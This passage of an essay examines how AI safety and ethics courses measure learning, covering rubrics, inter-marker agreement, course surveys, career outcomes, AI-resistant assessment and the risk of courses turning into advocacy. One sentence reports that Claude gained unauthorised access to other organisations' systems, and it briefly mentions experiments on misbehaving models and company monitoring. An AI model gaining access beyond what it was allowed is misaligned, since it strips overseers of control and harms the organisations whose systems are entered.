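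The rubric is marked out of 12, but a student can score well and still have a serious gap. One who scores 10 with no marks for reading the result would tell the hospital that 300 clean letters prove the assistant safe. It therefore makes sense to require at least one mark in every row for a pass. The rubric has no row for good writing, partly because an AI model can supply it.

In *blind marking*, the markers don't know whose work they are reading. To measure a course's effect, the organiser should also hide when students wrote each plan, because markers who expect better work at the end of the course might score it higher. Students could write one plan in the first week and another in the last, each for a different system, with half the class taking the systems in the opposite order. The markers then read all the plans shuffled together. The vocabulary may still reveal which plans are late,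 so the organiser can ask markers to guess when each was written and check whether they do better than chance.

Two people should mark each plan separately, because a score that depends on the marker says little about the student. Suppose they decide whether each of 40 plans passes. They agree on 24 passes and 8 fails, and each passes 4 plans that the other fails. They agree on 32 plans, or 80%, which sounds good. But each marker passes 70% of the plans, so two people who handed out passes at random at that rate would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A common measure called *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

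(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

That is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so the markers should discuss the eight disputed plans, reword the rubric where they read it differently, and test their agreement again on new plans. High agreement is necessary but not enough, since two markers who are both impressed by long plans will agree and still be wrong.

### Results from safety courses

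At the end of the Tokyo course, the university sent all 35 students an anonymous questionnaire, and 19 replied. Tan and colleagues report that 57.9% of respondents rated "ethics & safety reasoning" as sufficiently achieved and 26.3% as somewhat achieved, for a total of 16 people (84%). Depending on how the other 16 students would have answered, the share of the whole class who considered it at least somewhat achieved could be anywhere from 46% (16 of 35) to 91% (32 of 35).

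Because that one item covered both subjects, the 84% can't show that students learned to plan a test. Machine learning fundamentals, the breadth of AI applications and overall satisfaction also each received one of the top two ratings from 16 of the 19 respondents. The course may have done equally well at everything, but it seems at least as likely that most respondents liked the course and rated every part of it highly. In that case, the 84% would measure satisfaction. The published percentages can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show how each person answered across the items.

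Tan and colleagues did not test students at the start or have the final reports marked blind. They acknowledge both gaps and plan to fill them. One team's project became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. This is the only outcome they report that someone outside the course judged. It shows that at least one team could do good work, though that team might have been strong before it enrolled.

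Harvard reports more detailed ratings for its 2025 course. The overall average was 4.43 out of 5 from 35 of the 65 students, compared with a department average of 3.99. Feedback on students' work averaged 3.59 from 32 students, nine of whom called it fair or unsatisfactory. The department's average for feedback was only 3.68, so this may be a weakness of the department more than of the course. Comments ranged from "Barely any feedback" to praise for its thoroughness. One student, whose group hadn't known how closely its replication had to match the original paper, asked for a clearer rubric.

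Poor feedback matters more in a safety course than the modest number suggests, because a student who reads a clean result as proof of safety will keep doing so until somebody points out the mistake. The questionnaire had no item on whether students could plan a test. The closest item, on whether assignments had helped develop research skills for a possible dissertation, received an average rating of 4.48 from 29 people. Eighteen of 32 also said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so". That enthusiasm is worth having, but it does not show that students are good at AI safety work.

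Tests of knowledge are rare. Zhan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Building Pathways into Trustworthy AI (TAI) Technology*, gave one before and after an eight-week summer programme in Cincinnati for high school students and first-year undergraduates. The programme taught introductory AI for about 20 hours a week and included demonstrations of models failing on unfamiliar data and on manipulated inputs. Among the 32 students who took both tests, the average score rose from 6.43 to 8.87 out of 11. The roughly 160 hours of teaching are a more likely cause than anything else the students did that summer, but the study had no comparison group, so Zhan and colleagues rightly report the gain without claiming that the programme caused it.

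The test covered knowledge of AI in general. For skills closer to safety competence, such as reasoning about effects on society, the programme measured only how confident students felt. But the students had also compared their models' performance across groups of people and documented the models' limitations. Two blind markers scoring that documentation against a rubric could have provided much better evidence. Zhan and colleagues list performance-based assessment as future work.

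Shehu, who designed and taught the George Mason course open to all subjects, coded students' work at four points in the semester and found a progression from intuitive descriptions to technically grounded designs with safeguards. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire because it concerns the work itself. However, Shehu knew which stage each piece of work came from, and the later assignments demanded more. Students asked for a design with safeguards in a final project will produce one, even if they could have done so in the first week. Setting the same small task at the start and end of the course would show whether the progression came from learning or from the more demanding assignments.

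### Project completion and careers

BlueDot has tracked its courses for longer than most universities have tracked theirs. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that half of the participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March 2024 and 17% in February 2023. Judges rated 56% of the submissions as high quality, up from 42% in March, so 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project.

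Completion measures persistence as much as skill, and the completion rate probably rose because BlueDot gave people templates and regular check-ins. The rise in quality is harder to interpret because June was the first round for which BlueDot formally hired judges, who scored the projects on a rubric. It had previously relied on staff, facilitators and other contacts, so the new judges may have been more generous. Having them re-mark some of the March projects would have shown whether they were. Jones thinks the course did an "okay, but not excellent" job on skills. Participants picked up knowledge well, but most of them went only from poor to okay at telling good research ideas from bad ones.

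BlueDot Impact's main aim is to get people working on AI safety, so it also tracks their careers. Its *2022 AI Alignment course impact* covers the 342 people who were offered a place on that year's course. BlueDot estimated from their applications that 18 already worked on AI safety. It later searched their online profiles, sent out a survey in January 2024, and concluded that 123 (about 36%) now worked on AI safety roughly full-time.

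The course may not be responsible for the whole increase of 105 people, because 85 of them had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot believes that most of those 20, or at most 6% of the people with offers, would not be in AI safety without the course, though its conclusion counts all 20. The course may well have helped the other 85 find a job sooner, as BlueDot argues from their survey answers, but people who are grateful for a course may overestimate how much it helped them.

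BlueDot turned down about 108 of the 450 applicants to its 2022 course, and following them up would have given it a rough comparison group. They would have differed from the people it accepted, but not by much if they had only just missed a place. The follow-up would also have shown how many entered the field without the course in those two years, when interest in AI was growing quickly. BlueDot admits that in 2022 it did not know who was attending the sessions or doing the reading, so some of the 342 people it accepted may have done very little of the course.

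Newer figures come with less explanation. In November 2026, BlueDot Impact said on its home page that it had more than 10,000 alumni and that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. It didn't define an impactful role or explain how it counted them. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, but on the page for its technical course, BlueDot says only that "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. Both statements could be true if many people never graduated, or if the 25% covers only recent rounds. The pages don't include enough detail to tell, and the 25% can't be compared with the 2022 result to show a trend.

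Career outcomes are evidence from real life, but they measure whether graduates get jobs rather than how well they do them. They also combine the effects of teaching and selection. Suppose a programme admits 100 people, 60 of whom would have found jobs in AI safety anyway. If 70 have such jobs a year later, the programme can advertise a 70% success rate, although it raised the number by only 10. Another programme could advertise 80% without teaching anything if it admitted 100 people, 80 of whom would have found such jobs anyway.

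The field's top programmes are highly selective. For its summer 2026 round, the research fellowship MATS had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places and scored many of them on research and technical skills before the fellowship began. An analysis of its 2025 alumni survey describes the results as evidence about the upper bound of the fellowship's impact, since successful alumni are more likely to reply. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. So even where the fellowship was responsible for someone's career, teaching may have been only part of the reason. Researchers could use MATS's ranked waiting lists to make a good comparison between people who just got in and people who just missed out.

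ARENA, a London programme that teaches machine learning skills for safety work, lists finding high-quality participants among its criteria for success. Its 27 participants in September 2025 rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10. Participants in the next round rated their own skills before and after the programme, and ARENA then asked them how accurate their first rating had been. Roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves or got it right. These errors may partly cancel out in the average, but for perhaps two-thirds of the participants the difference between the two ratings is a poor measure of what they learned. A short practical task on the first and last days would avoid this problem, and ARENA could take one from its existing week on evaluating language models.

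### Measured effects of ethics teaching

Ethics teachers have the same problem and have worked on it for longer. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues note in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) that most courses rely on students' own reports of satisfaction or awareness. For example, after a Harvard pilot placed philosophers in computing courses, 85% of students agreed that the guest lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues. They also describe work by Horton and colleagues, who followed students across semesters with a questionnaire on interest in ethics and confidence in dealing with it. Scores rose after one ethics module, did not rise further with several modules in the same semester, fell between semesters and recovered after another module. Safety educators have published nothing comparable on how long the effects of their courses last.

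*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of modules lasting one or two class sessions at Northeastern University. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed students before and after the modules, asking them to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Of 431 students, 189 remained after the researchers excluded those who had missed the sessions, rushed the survey or failed to complete both parts properly.

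| Statement (shortened) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Designers should consider the moral side of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
| Whatever the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need experts from other disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
| Control: I was sure of my major before I enrolled | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

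The last statement, the control, is about the past, so a module could not have changed whether it was true. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08, as much as agreement with the statement about moral choices. Compared with this drift, only the changes on values in design and on the law remained statistically significant. Without the control, Kopec and colleagues would have found all three changes significant.

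Some items left little room for improvement, since 64% of students already fully agreed that designers should consider the moral side of each choice. The study had no comparison group. It also measured whether students agreed with statements, and a student can agree that design involves values without being able to say which values a hiring model involves. The students wrote this kind of analysis for a grade, and those assignments could have provided a better test.

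The most careful instrument comes from Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. They surveyed two samples of American computing students and professionals, with 474 and 464 usable responses, to check whether their questions measured distinct and stable attitudes. People who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism felt more able to deal with ethical issues (standardised coefficient 0.30, where 0 means no association) and had more faith that workplaces would respond (0.27). Their scores for valuing the perspectives of marginalised groups were not significantly higher.

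They were also somewhat more likely to hold what Padiyath and colleagues call techno-solutionist beliefs (0.17), such as the belief that the right techniques can always correct a biased dataset. Ethics courses may encourage these beliefs by presenting moral problems as technical puzzles. But the survey measured these associations at a single point in time, so it can't establish what explains them. Confident people may choose ethics courses, and optimists may rate both themselves and technology highly.

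Padiyath and colleagues wrote questions on whether people recognise the limits of computing and data, the part of the index closest to safety competence. The answers were inconsistent with one another, scoring 0.38 on a measure for which 0.7 is the usual minimum, so the researchers dropped the scale. Asking people whether they agree that technology has limits is apparently a poor test of whether they understand those limits. Showing them a system and asking where it would break seems more promising.

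Abdalla and colleagues studied a real decision by surveying 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked pay first among six named considerations in a job (average rank 2.31) and ethical concerns last (5.01). One said they would take an internship "from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". The researchers then compared each person's stated concerns with the companies they had applied to. Among those with a conflict, such as someone worried about privacy who had applied to a company with a poor privacy record, 55% said that learning of the record made them less likely to apply.

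This study comes closer than the others to measuring conduct, but it can't show that ethics teaching fails. Nearly all the respondents attended universities that required some ethics teaching, so there was no untaught group for comparison, and students without it might have cared even less about ethics. The sample was also small and came partly from Reddit. A low rank for ethics also doesn't rule out good moral reasoning, since a graduate who needs to pay the rent may have thought hard about the choice and still applied.

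### Which field measures its aims better

Ethics teaching currently has stronger evidence about what students learn than safety teaching does. Ethics researchers have a tested questionnaire, a pre-registered study with a control statement, follow-up over several semesters and at least one study of a real decision. Safety courses mostly have end-of-course ratings from volunteers and career counts by the organisations that run the courses.

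The lead is smaller than it looks, because ethics courses usually aim to teach judgment, while these studies measured attitudes, confidence and job choices. None had markers assess how well students reason about a hard case. Such reasoning is hard to mark when good arguments can lead to opposite conclusions, but markers could still score whether a student considered the people affected and answered the strongest objection.

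Safety competence is easier to assess than ethics, but safety teachers have barely started assessing it. They can check directly whether a student finds a planted error, such as a wrong dose. Making 40 AI outputs for such a test takes a few days, much less work than validating a questionnaire with nearly a thousand people. If a handful of courses shared the same sets of outputs and kept them private, they could have better assessments than ethics courses within a year or two.

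### When AI can write the report

A report used to be decent evidence that its author understood the subject. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that 94% of British undergraduates surveyed in 2026 used generative AI to help with assessed work. In a few minutes, a current model could probably write a plan, including the upper bound, that scores well on the rubric above. Half of the Tokyo course's grade is based on a report and a presentation of this kind.

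Banning AI and trying to catch students who use it is a weak approach to assessment. Mahmoud (2026) points out in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* that the same use of AI can be legitimate in one assignment and forbidden in the next. Graduates will also have AI at work. Leaving assessment unchanged is no better, because students can finish a task with AI without learning to do it themselves. Mahmoud cites a review of 72 studies that found short-term gains in efficiency but weak transfer from AI-assisted work to independent skill.

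Mahmoud proposes that students who use AI should still have to explain the work, verify it, modify it and account for it. The proposal concerns software, but it suits a test plan well:

- **Explain.** Why 300 letters, and what would 100 have told the hospital?
- **Verify.** Here is an AI-written plan with a mistake in it. Where is the mistake?
- **Modify.** The graders have now found one severe error. Does the assistant still pass?
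- **Account.** Which decisions did you leave to the AI, and how did you check them?

The request to modify the plan is probably the hardest to answer convincingly in conversation without understanding the plan. A student who understands it knows that the assistant now fails and can say what to do next, while someone who pasted it in may not see why a single error matters. The teacher can also ask for a change a month later, when the student no longer has the AI conversation to hand. Mahmoud suggests mixing tasks that restrict, permit or require AI, which would let a teacher see what students can do alone and with help.

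Another option is to have students do some of their work in class, where the instructor watches and questions them. Shehu does this partly to limit how much thinking students hand over to AI. Teams then defend their final projects before evaluators from outside the university.

Shrivastava lets students use as much AI as they like and gives extra credit only for beating it. Before the assignment, the teacher collects and scores AI-made solutions. Students earn marks above the baseline if no AI solution matches or beats their own solution's combination of scores.

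In a safety course, students could build an automatic checker that flags faulty discharge letters. It would be scored on the share of faulty letters it catches and the share of sound letters it doesn't flag. Suppose the best AI-made checkers are A, which scores 0.8 and 0.6, and B, which scores 0.5 and 0.9. On a graph of the two scores, each checker covers the rectangle between the origin and its point. A covers 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and B covers 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Their overlap is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so together they cover 0.48 + 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.63.

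A student's checker that scores 0.7 and 0.8 extends the covered area to 0.67, for a surplus of 0.04. It catches fewer faults than A, but with half as many false alarms. A checker that scores 0.7 and 0.6 adds no area, because A already does at least as well on both, so the student who submits it gets only the baseline grade. The teacher doesn't have to work out who or what wrote the code.

The surplus shows that the checker is better, but not why. A student with a newer model or a bigger budget than the teacher might beat the baseline with little understanding, so Shrivastava recommends backing the score with design reports, records of prompts and oral checks. The proposal was untried when the paper appeared in June 2026, but Shrivastava planned to use it that autumn at Rice University for an assignment on a compact way of storing sets of data.

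Even if this approach works there, it suits future engineers and researchers better than the hospital's adviser. No program can automatically score a test plan. Beginners will also rarely beat a strong model, so a course that gave credit only for beating one would fail people who had learned what they needed. An adviser who can tell that an AI-written plan samples only routine patients is useful to the hospital, even if they could not have written a better one.

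A more modest version of the idea, giving the recognition test to a current AI model first, would help any safety teacher. If the model scores 0.9 and students using it also score 0.9, the teacher learns nothing about the students. The teacher could then keep the faults the model misses and see whether students with AI catch them. These would probably include omissions that only someone who knows how the ward works would notice. Students should also take a separate set without AI, because a person who can't find any faults alone can't tell when the model is wrong.

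Oral checks take less time than teachers may fear. At ten minutes each, 35 students take just under six hours and Harvard's 65 take about eleven. Oral checks make blind marking harder because the examiner sees and hears the student. Students who are nervous or working in a second language may also do worse than they should. One remedy is to ask everyone questions of the same kind and difficulty, record the answers, and have a second marker score the transcripts without names.

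## Teaching a skill or promoting a view

Teaching someone to assess a risk means helping them work out how large it is, whatever the answer, rather than persuading them that it is large. If the teacher would see it as a failure when a student reasons carefully and concludes that the risk is small, the course is at least partly advocacy.

Teaching can make students more worried without advocating a view. A doctor who learns how often AI summaries leave things out, for example, ought to worry more. The teaching should be judged by whether students' conclusions follow the evidence. Suppose students in two classes read two arguments that an AI system is dangerous, one based on repeated tests and the other on a single anecdote, and rate how convincing they find each from 0 to 10.

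| | Argument from repeated tests | Argument from one anecdote |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes before the course | 5 | 5 |
| Class A after the course | 7 | 3 |
| Class B after the course | 8 | 8 |

Students in class A are no more convinced on average, but they have learned to tell a good argument from a bad one. Students in class B have only become easier to convince. A questionnaire about how worried students felt would probably show a big effect in class B and none in class A. A third class might learn to dismiss AI risk and give both arguments a 2, which would be no better.

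### A reading list from one school of thought

A reading list of accurate texts can still mislead students if it leaves out the best objections. *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, by a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism club, describes an introductory course that covered several ways of doing good and ended with threats to humanity, including AI. In the last week of the course, the president asked five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. The president pushed the two who chose AI safety, neither of whom had a background in AI, to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

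This was not a safety course, and the former president admits to probably overestimating discussion leaders' influence, because the people who stay often agreed from the start. One commenter on the post points out that it is easier for a club to count new AI safety researchers than to count people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how ideas spread through the wider AI safety community, including through career advice, forums and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their work as showing a close-knit network that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. Agreement among ten authors from such a network is weaker evidence for a view than agreement among ten people who reached it independently.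 A student who sees only the reading list can't tell whether its authors reached their views independently.

A list can also be narrow in its methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) credits safety fellowships with training junior researchers well but says they reflect the field's "methodological insularity". Cost is one reason. A purely computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands. An equally narrow course might teach students to test the discharge assistant but not to test whether doctors catch its errors as they are supposed to.

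A reading list needs opposing views when the course tells students how much danger AI poses. A short course on red-teaming that makes no such claim can reasonably assign only papers on how to do it.

### A course that leads to a job

BlueDot Impact trains people to work on a risk that it already considers large. Its mission, according to *About this blog*, is "to build the workforce that protects humanity". On the page for its technical course, BlueDot says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course", in which staff look for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers. In an earlier post, it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and said the number had to reach 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes.

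To plan its current courses, BlueDot Impact interviewed more than 50 experts from the AI safety community. They disagreed widely about strategy, with proposals ranging from central government control of AI training to full decentralisation. The resulting plan has five layers of defence, and BlueDot wrote that "the debate shouldn't be whether we need these defensive layers", only how thick to make them. A sceptic could still argue for very thin layers. However, the experts had chosen to work on AI safety, so they were not the best people to ask whether others exaggerate the problem.

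The aim also affects who takes the course. *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* is about BlueDot's main introduction to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks. It tells applicants that the course omits fairness metrics and bias in hiring tools, and asks whether they will act on what they learn within six months. BlueDot rejects more than half of applicants. The course page, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, addresses people who already doubt that AGI companies have a serious plan, so participants probably hear few sceptics in discussion.

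The course makes room for doubt. The fourth of its five units, as listed in the online curriculum, includes lessons called "Examining the objections" and "Your assessment of the situation". The fifth, "Start Contributing", seems to have little to offer someone who has concluded that the risks are small. An older account of BlueDot Impact's aims contains the same tension. The organisation wanted students to evaluate the arguments for why a topic matters, but said its impact relied on graduates acting to reduce catastrophic risks. These aims conflict only when a student rejects the arguments.

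In BlueDot's defence, medicine and engineering also train people for a mission, and people don't generally object to medical schools teaching students to fight disease. BlueDot is also open about its aims. It tells applicants what the course leaves out and links to ethics courses that might suit them better. This makes the course easier to judge by its aims than one with the same outlook and a neutral title.

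The comparison with medicine has limits. Medical students also learn when a treatment does more harm than good, and outside bodies accredit their schools. Informed people also disagree about how dangerous future AI will be, as they do not about cancer. The comparison works best for courses on present failures, because an AI system that writes the wrong dose in a discharge letter is a problem whatever anyone thinks about AGI.

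Some of BlueDot Impact's work is plainly advocacy. MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* lists projects that BlueDot's chief executive offers to supervise, including one to convince a group such as maths olympiad winners "to go all-in on AI safety". This is a project for research fellows rather than a lesson, and there is nothing wrong with open advocacy. A teacher who borrows BlueDot's materials for a university course should still check them for recruiting content. By early 2024, BlueDot estimated that over 100 local groups were using its curricula.

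### A company explains its own safeguards

People who build a safeguard usually know more about it than anyone else, which makes them valuable guest speakers, but they also have an interest in making it look effective. They can teach students how a filter catches dangerous requests, but if they also claim that the filter makes the product safe enough, students need evidence from someone else.

Harvard's 2025 course had many guests from AI companies, and most students who commented on them were delighted. But one student wrote in the course evaluation that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel", although much of that work is speculative. The student wanted more whole-class discussion and more encouragement to question the guests. The staff also posted recordings of nearly every class on YouTube, which the student thought would keep discussions from becoming too controversial.

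Most of the other comments were favourable. Of the 29 students who answered a question about controversial topics, 27 felt comfortable expressing their views. The course also didn't lead students to a single view. One now considered AI safety the world's most important problem, while another still saw AI as "a normal technology" for the immediate future, with mundane but severe harms. A third had learned not to fear AI's rapid growth.

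But the complaint was mainly about whether students tested what the guests told them, and students' feeling comfortable doesn't show that they did. For example, students who heard only a company lecture on Anthropic's monitoring might never learn of METR's doubts about it. A teacher could assign an outside review alongside the lecture, ask students beforehand what evidence would convince them, and leave the last half hour unrecorded.

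### Who pays for the courses

*How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) reports on the money behind campus AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy, a funder started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to work on the threat of rogue AI. Student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year. Open Philanthropy also funded university teaching, including $31,773 for a University of Utah course on human-AI alignment (2023).

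At Stanford, the student organiser Gabriel Mukobi planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Mukobi's email advertising a seminar for course credit warned of human extinction but did not mention effective altruism, the movement that had introduced Mukobi to AI safety. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, said the conversation about AI had been "hijacked". Gebru and other critics argued that the safety movement drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage.

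The way AI safety courses are funded, taught and staffed is more worrying as a whole than in any one part. A funder who believes the risk is large pays for courses about it. The courses attract students who already half agree, assign readings by people who share the funder's view, and help the most convinced students find jobs. Some of those graduates teach the next course. Everyone involved may be sincere and well informed, but nobody is in a good position to notice if the first estimate of the risk was too high.

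But funding doesn't always determine what teachers think. Open Philanthropy gave the Stanford academics Paul Edwards and Steve Luby more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative on threats to human survival. Luby seemed to find the arguments about AI persuasive, but Edwards still considered climate change a bigger threat. They taught a class on human extinction together, so their students were exposed to both views. Critics also can't dismiss rogue AI as science fiction as easily as they could in 2023, because Claude has since gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although this doesn't show that extinction is likely.

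Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that algorithmic racism deserves a robust response and has the same cause as the more speculative risks, because in both cases AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. Levine added that others had paid too little attention to the speculative risks. Neglect is a fair reason for a charity to fund a subject. The claim about a shared cause is only partly right, because some harmful systems, like the hiring model that finds workers who can't leave, may do just what their owners want.

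### When students reach the "wrong" conclusion

*Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, by an instructor preparing to teach a course for the fourth time, lists five things that can go wrong:

- Students decide that alignment is a lost cause.
- The course lacks historical and philosophical context.
- Students get more excited about what AI can do than about the problem.
- Students suggest that sexist or racist algorithms matter more.
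- The course ends without any next steps.

The instructor says most of these hadn't happened in class. Missing context is an ordinary teaching fault, and the suggested remedy, teaching some history of AI and its rival schools, would help any student. Excitement about capabilities is different, because a student can understand every argument in the course and still be excited. The remedy for excitement is mostly good teaching, with clearer explanations and more examples, but the instructor seems to judge whether it worked partly by how students feel afterwards.

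For the question about racist algorithms, the instructor recommends presenting them as misalignment that is already happening, much as Levine did. That answers a student who thinks safety has nothing to do with present harms, but not one who thinks present harms deserve most of the money and attention. A better response would be to have the class compare the evidence for the two claims, and accept that some students will side with the objector.

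The instructor's next steps for students include further courses, careers and activism. These are useful to students who want them, as long as no student's grade depends on that interest.

### The same charge against ethics teaching

Ethics courses can have one-sided reading lists too. *You Can't Sit With Us* (Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei, 2021) examined 254 AI ethics courses from 132 universities, though full syllabi were available for only 84. It accuses the field of "exclusionary pedagogy", in which computer scientists reduce ethics to what their own methods can handle and leave out other kinds of knowledge.

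The reading lists mostly varied by department. Computer science courses often assigned Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, while courses in the humanities and social sciences favoured books such as Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and rarely assigned work by computer scientists. Only one course mentioned that disciplines use different methods, and none had an explicit plan to discuss the limits of its own discipline.

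Teachers may well discuss such limits without listing them in a syllabus, and these courses are now at least five years old. But later work reaches similar conclusions. A chapter in *Technology Ethics in Action* concludes that most undergraduate computer science ethics classes are uncritical and support the status quo. At the predominantly white institutions that Andrews and colleagues studied, only four mentioned justice. In *AI between ethicswashing and ethics*, a Stanford ethics teacher reports that some students have the opposite complaint and find academic ethics "boring, repetitive, virtue-signaling".

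Raji and colleagues object mainly to the idea that a technologist with a little ethics training can solve social problems alone, and less to recruitment. But this idea affects students much as recruitment does, because they don't learn what their teachers' methods miss. So teaching safety in an ethics department would not guarantee a balanced reading list.

### Opposing readings, replications and marks for criticism

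The easiest remedy is to assign opposing readings. A governance course at Aalborg University in Denmark requires *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions can keep people in control. A teacher could pair it with AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and soon make such arguments obsolete. Students could write down what each side expects by a given date and check the predictions whose dates have passed. Otherwise they may favor the better-written essay, or assume that both are equally good because both were assigned.

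Debates with assigned positions make students argue for a view they may not hold. BlueDot tried them with 24 participants in a four-day residential programme in Berkeley in late summer 2026. *Context Week*, its short account of the programme, reports that participants also read primary sources and drafted memos about their careers. It does not report whether anyone reasoned better afterwards.

Replication lets students test the field's claims, and BlueDot deserves credit for paying for it. By April 2026, BlueDot Impact (2026) had made 77 small grants worth over $50,000, mostly for the computing costs of people running evaluations, training small models or replicating safety research. In one student project, Ivan Wiryadi checked a published method for detecting high-stakes conversations from a language model's internal activity. Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian, a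 language absent from the detectors' training data. On one model, the chance that the detectors ranked a high-stakes conversation above an ordinary one fell only from 90.5% to 89.6%. The project also found a weakness in the method, a much larger drop of 6–13% from artificial training data to more natural conversations.

However, a student could replicate ten experiments on misbehaving models without ever asking how often the misbehaviour occurs in real use, or whether another problem deserves the effort more.

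Teachers can assess students on larger safety questions by giving marks for finding weaknesses in arguments. Students who swap safety cases already practise this, but they may be harsher on conclusions they dislike. A teacher could give everyone one argument that a system is dangerous and one that it is safe, each with a deliberate flaw, and award equal marks for finding each flaw. If most of the class found only the flaw in the argument that the system is safe, the teacher would have good reason to suspect that the course had taught them a view. Running the same exercise in the first week would show whether they already held that view.
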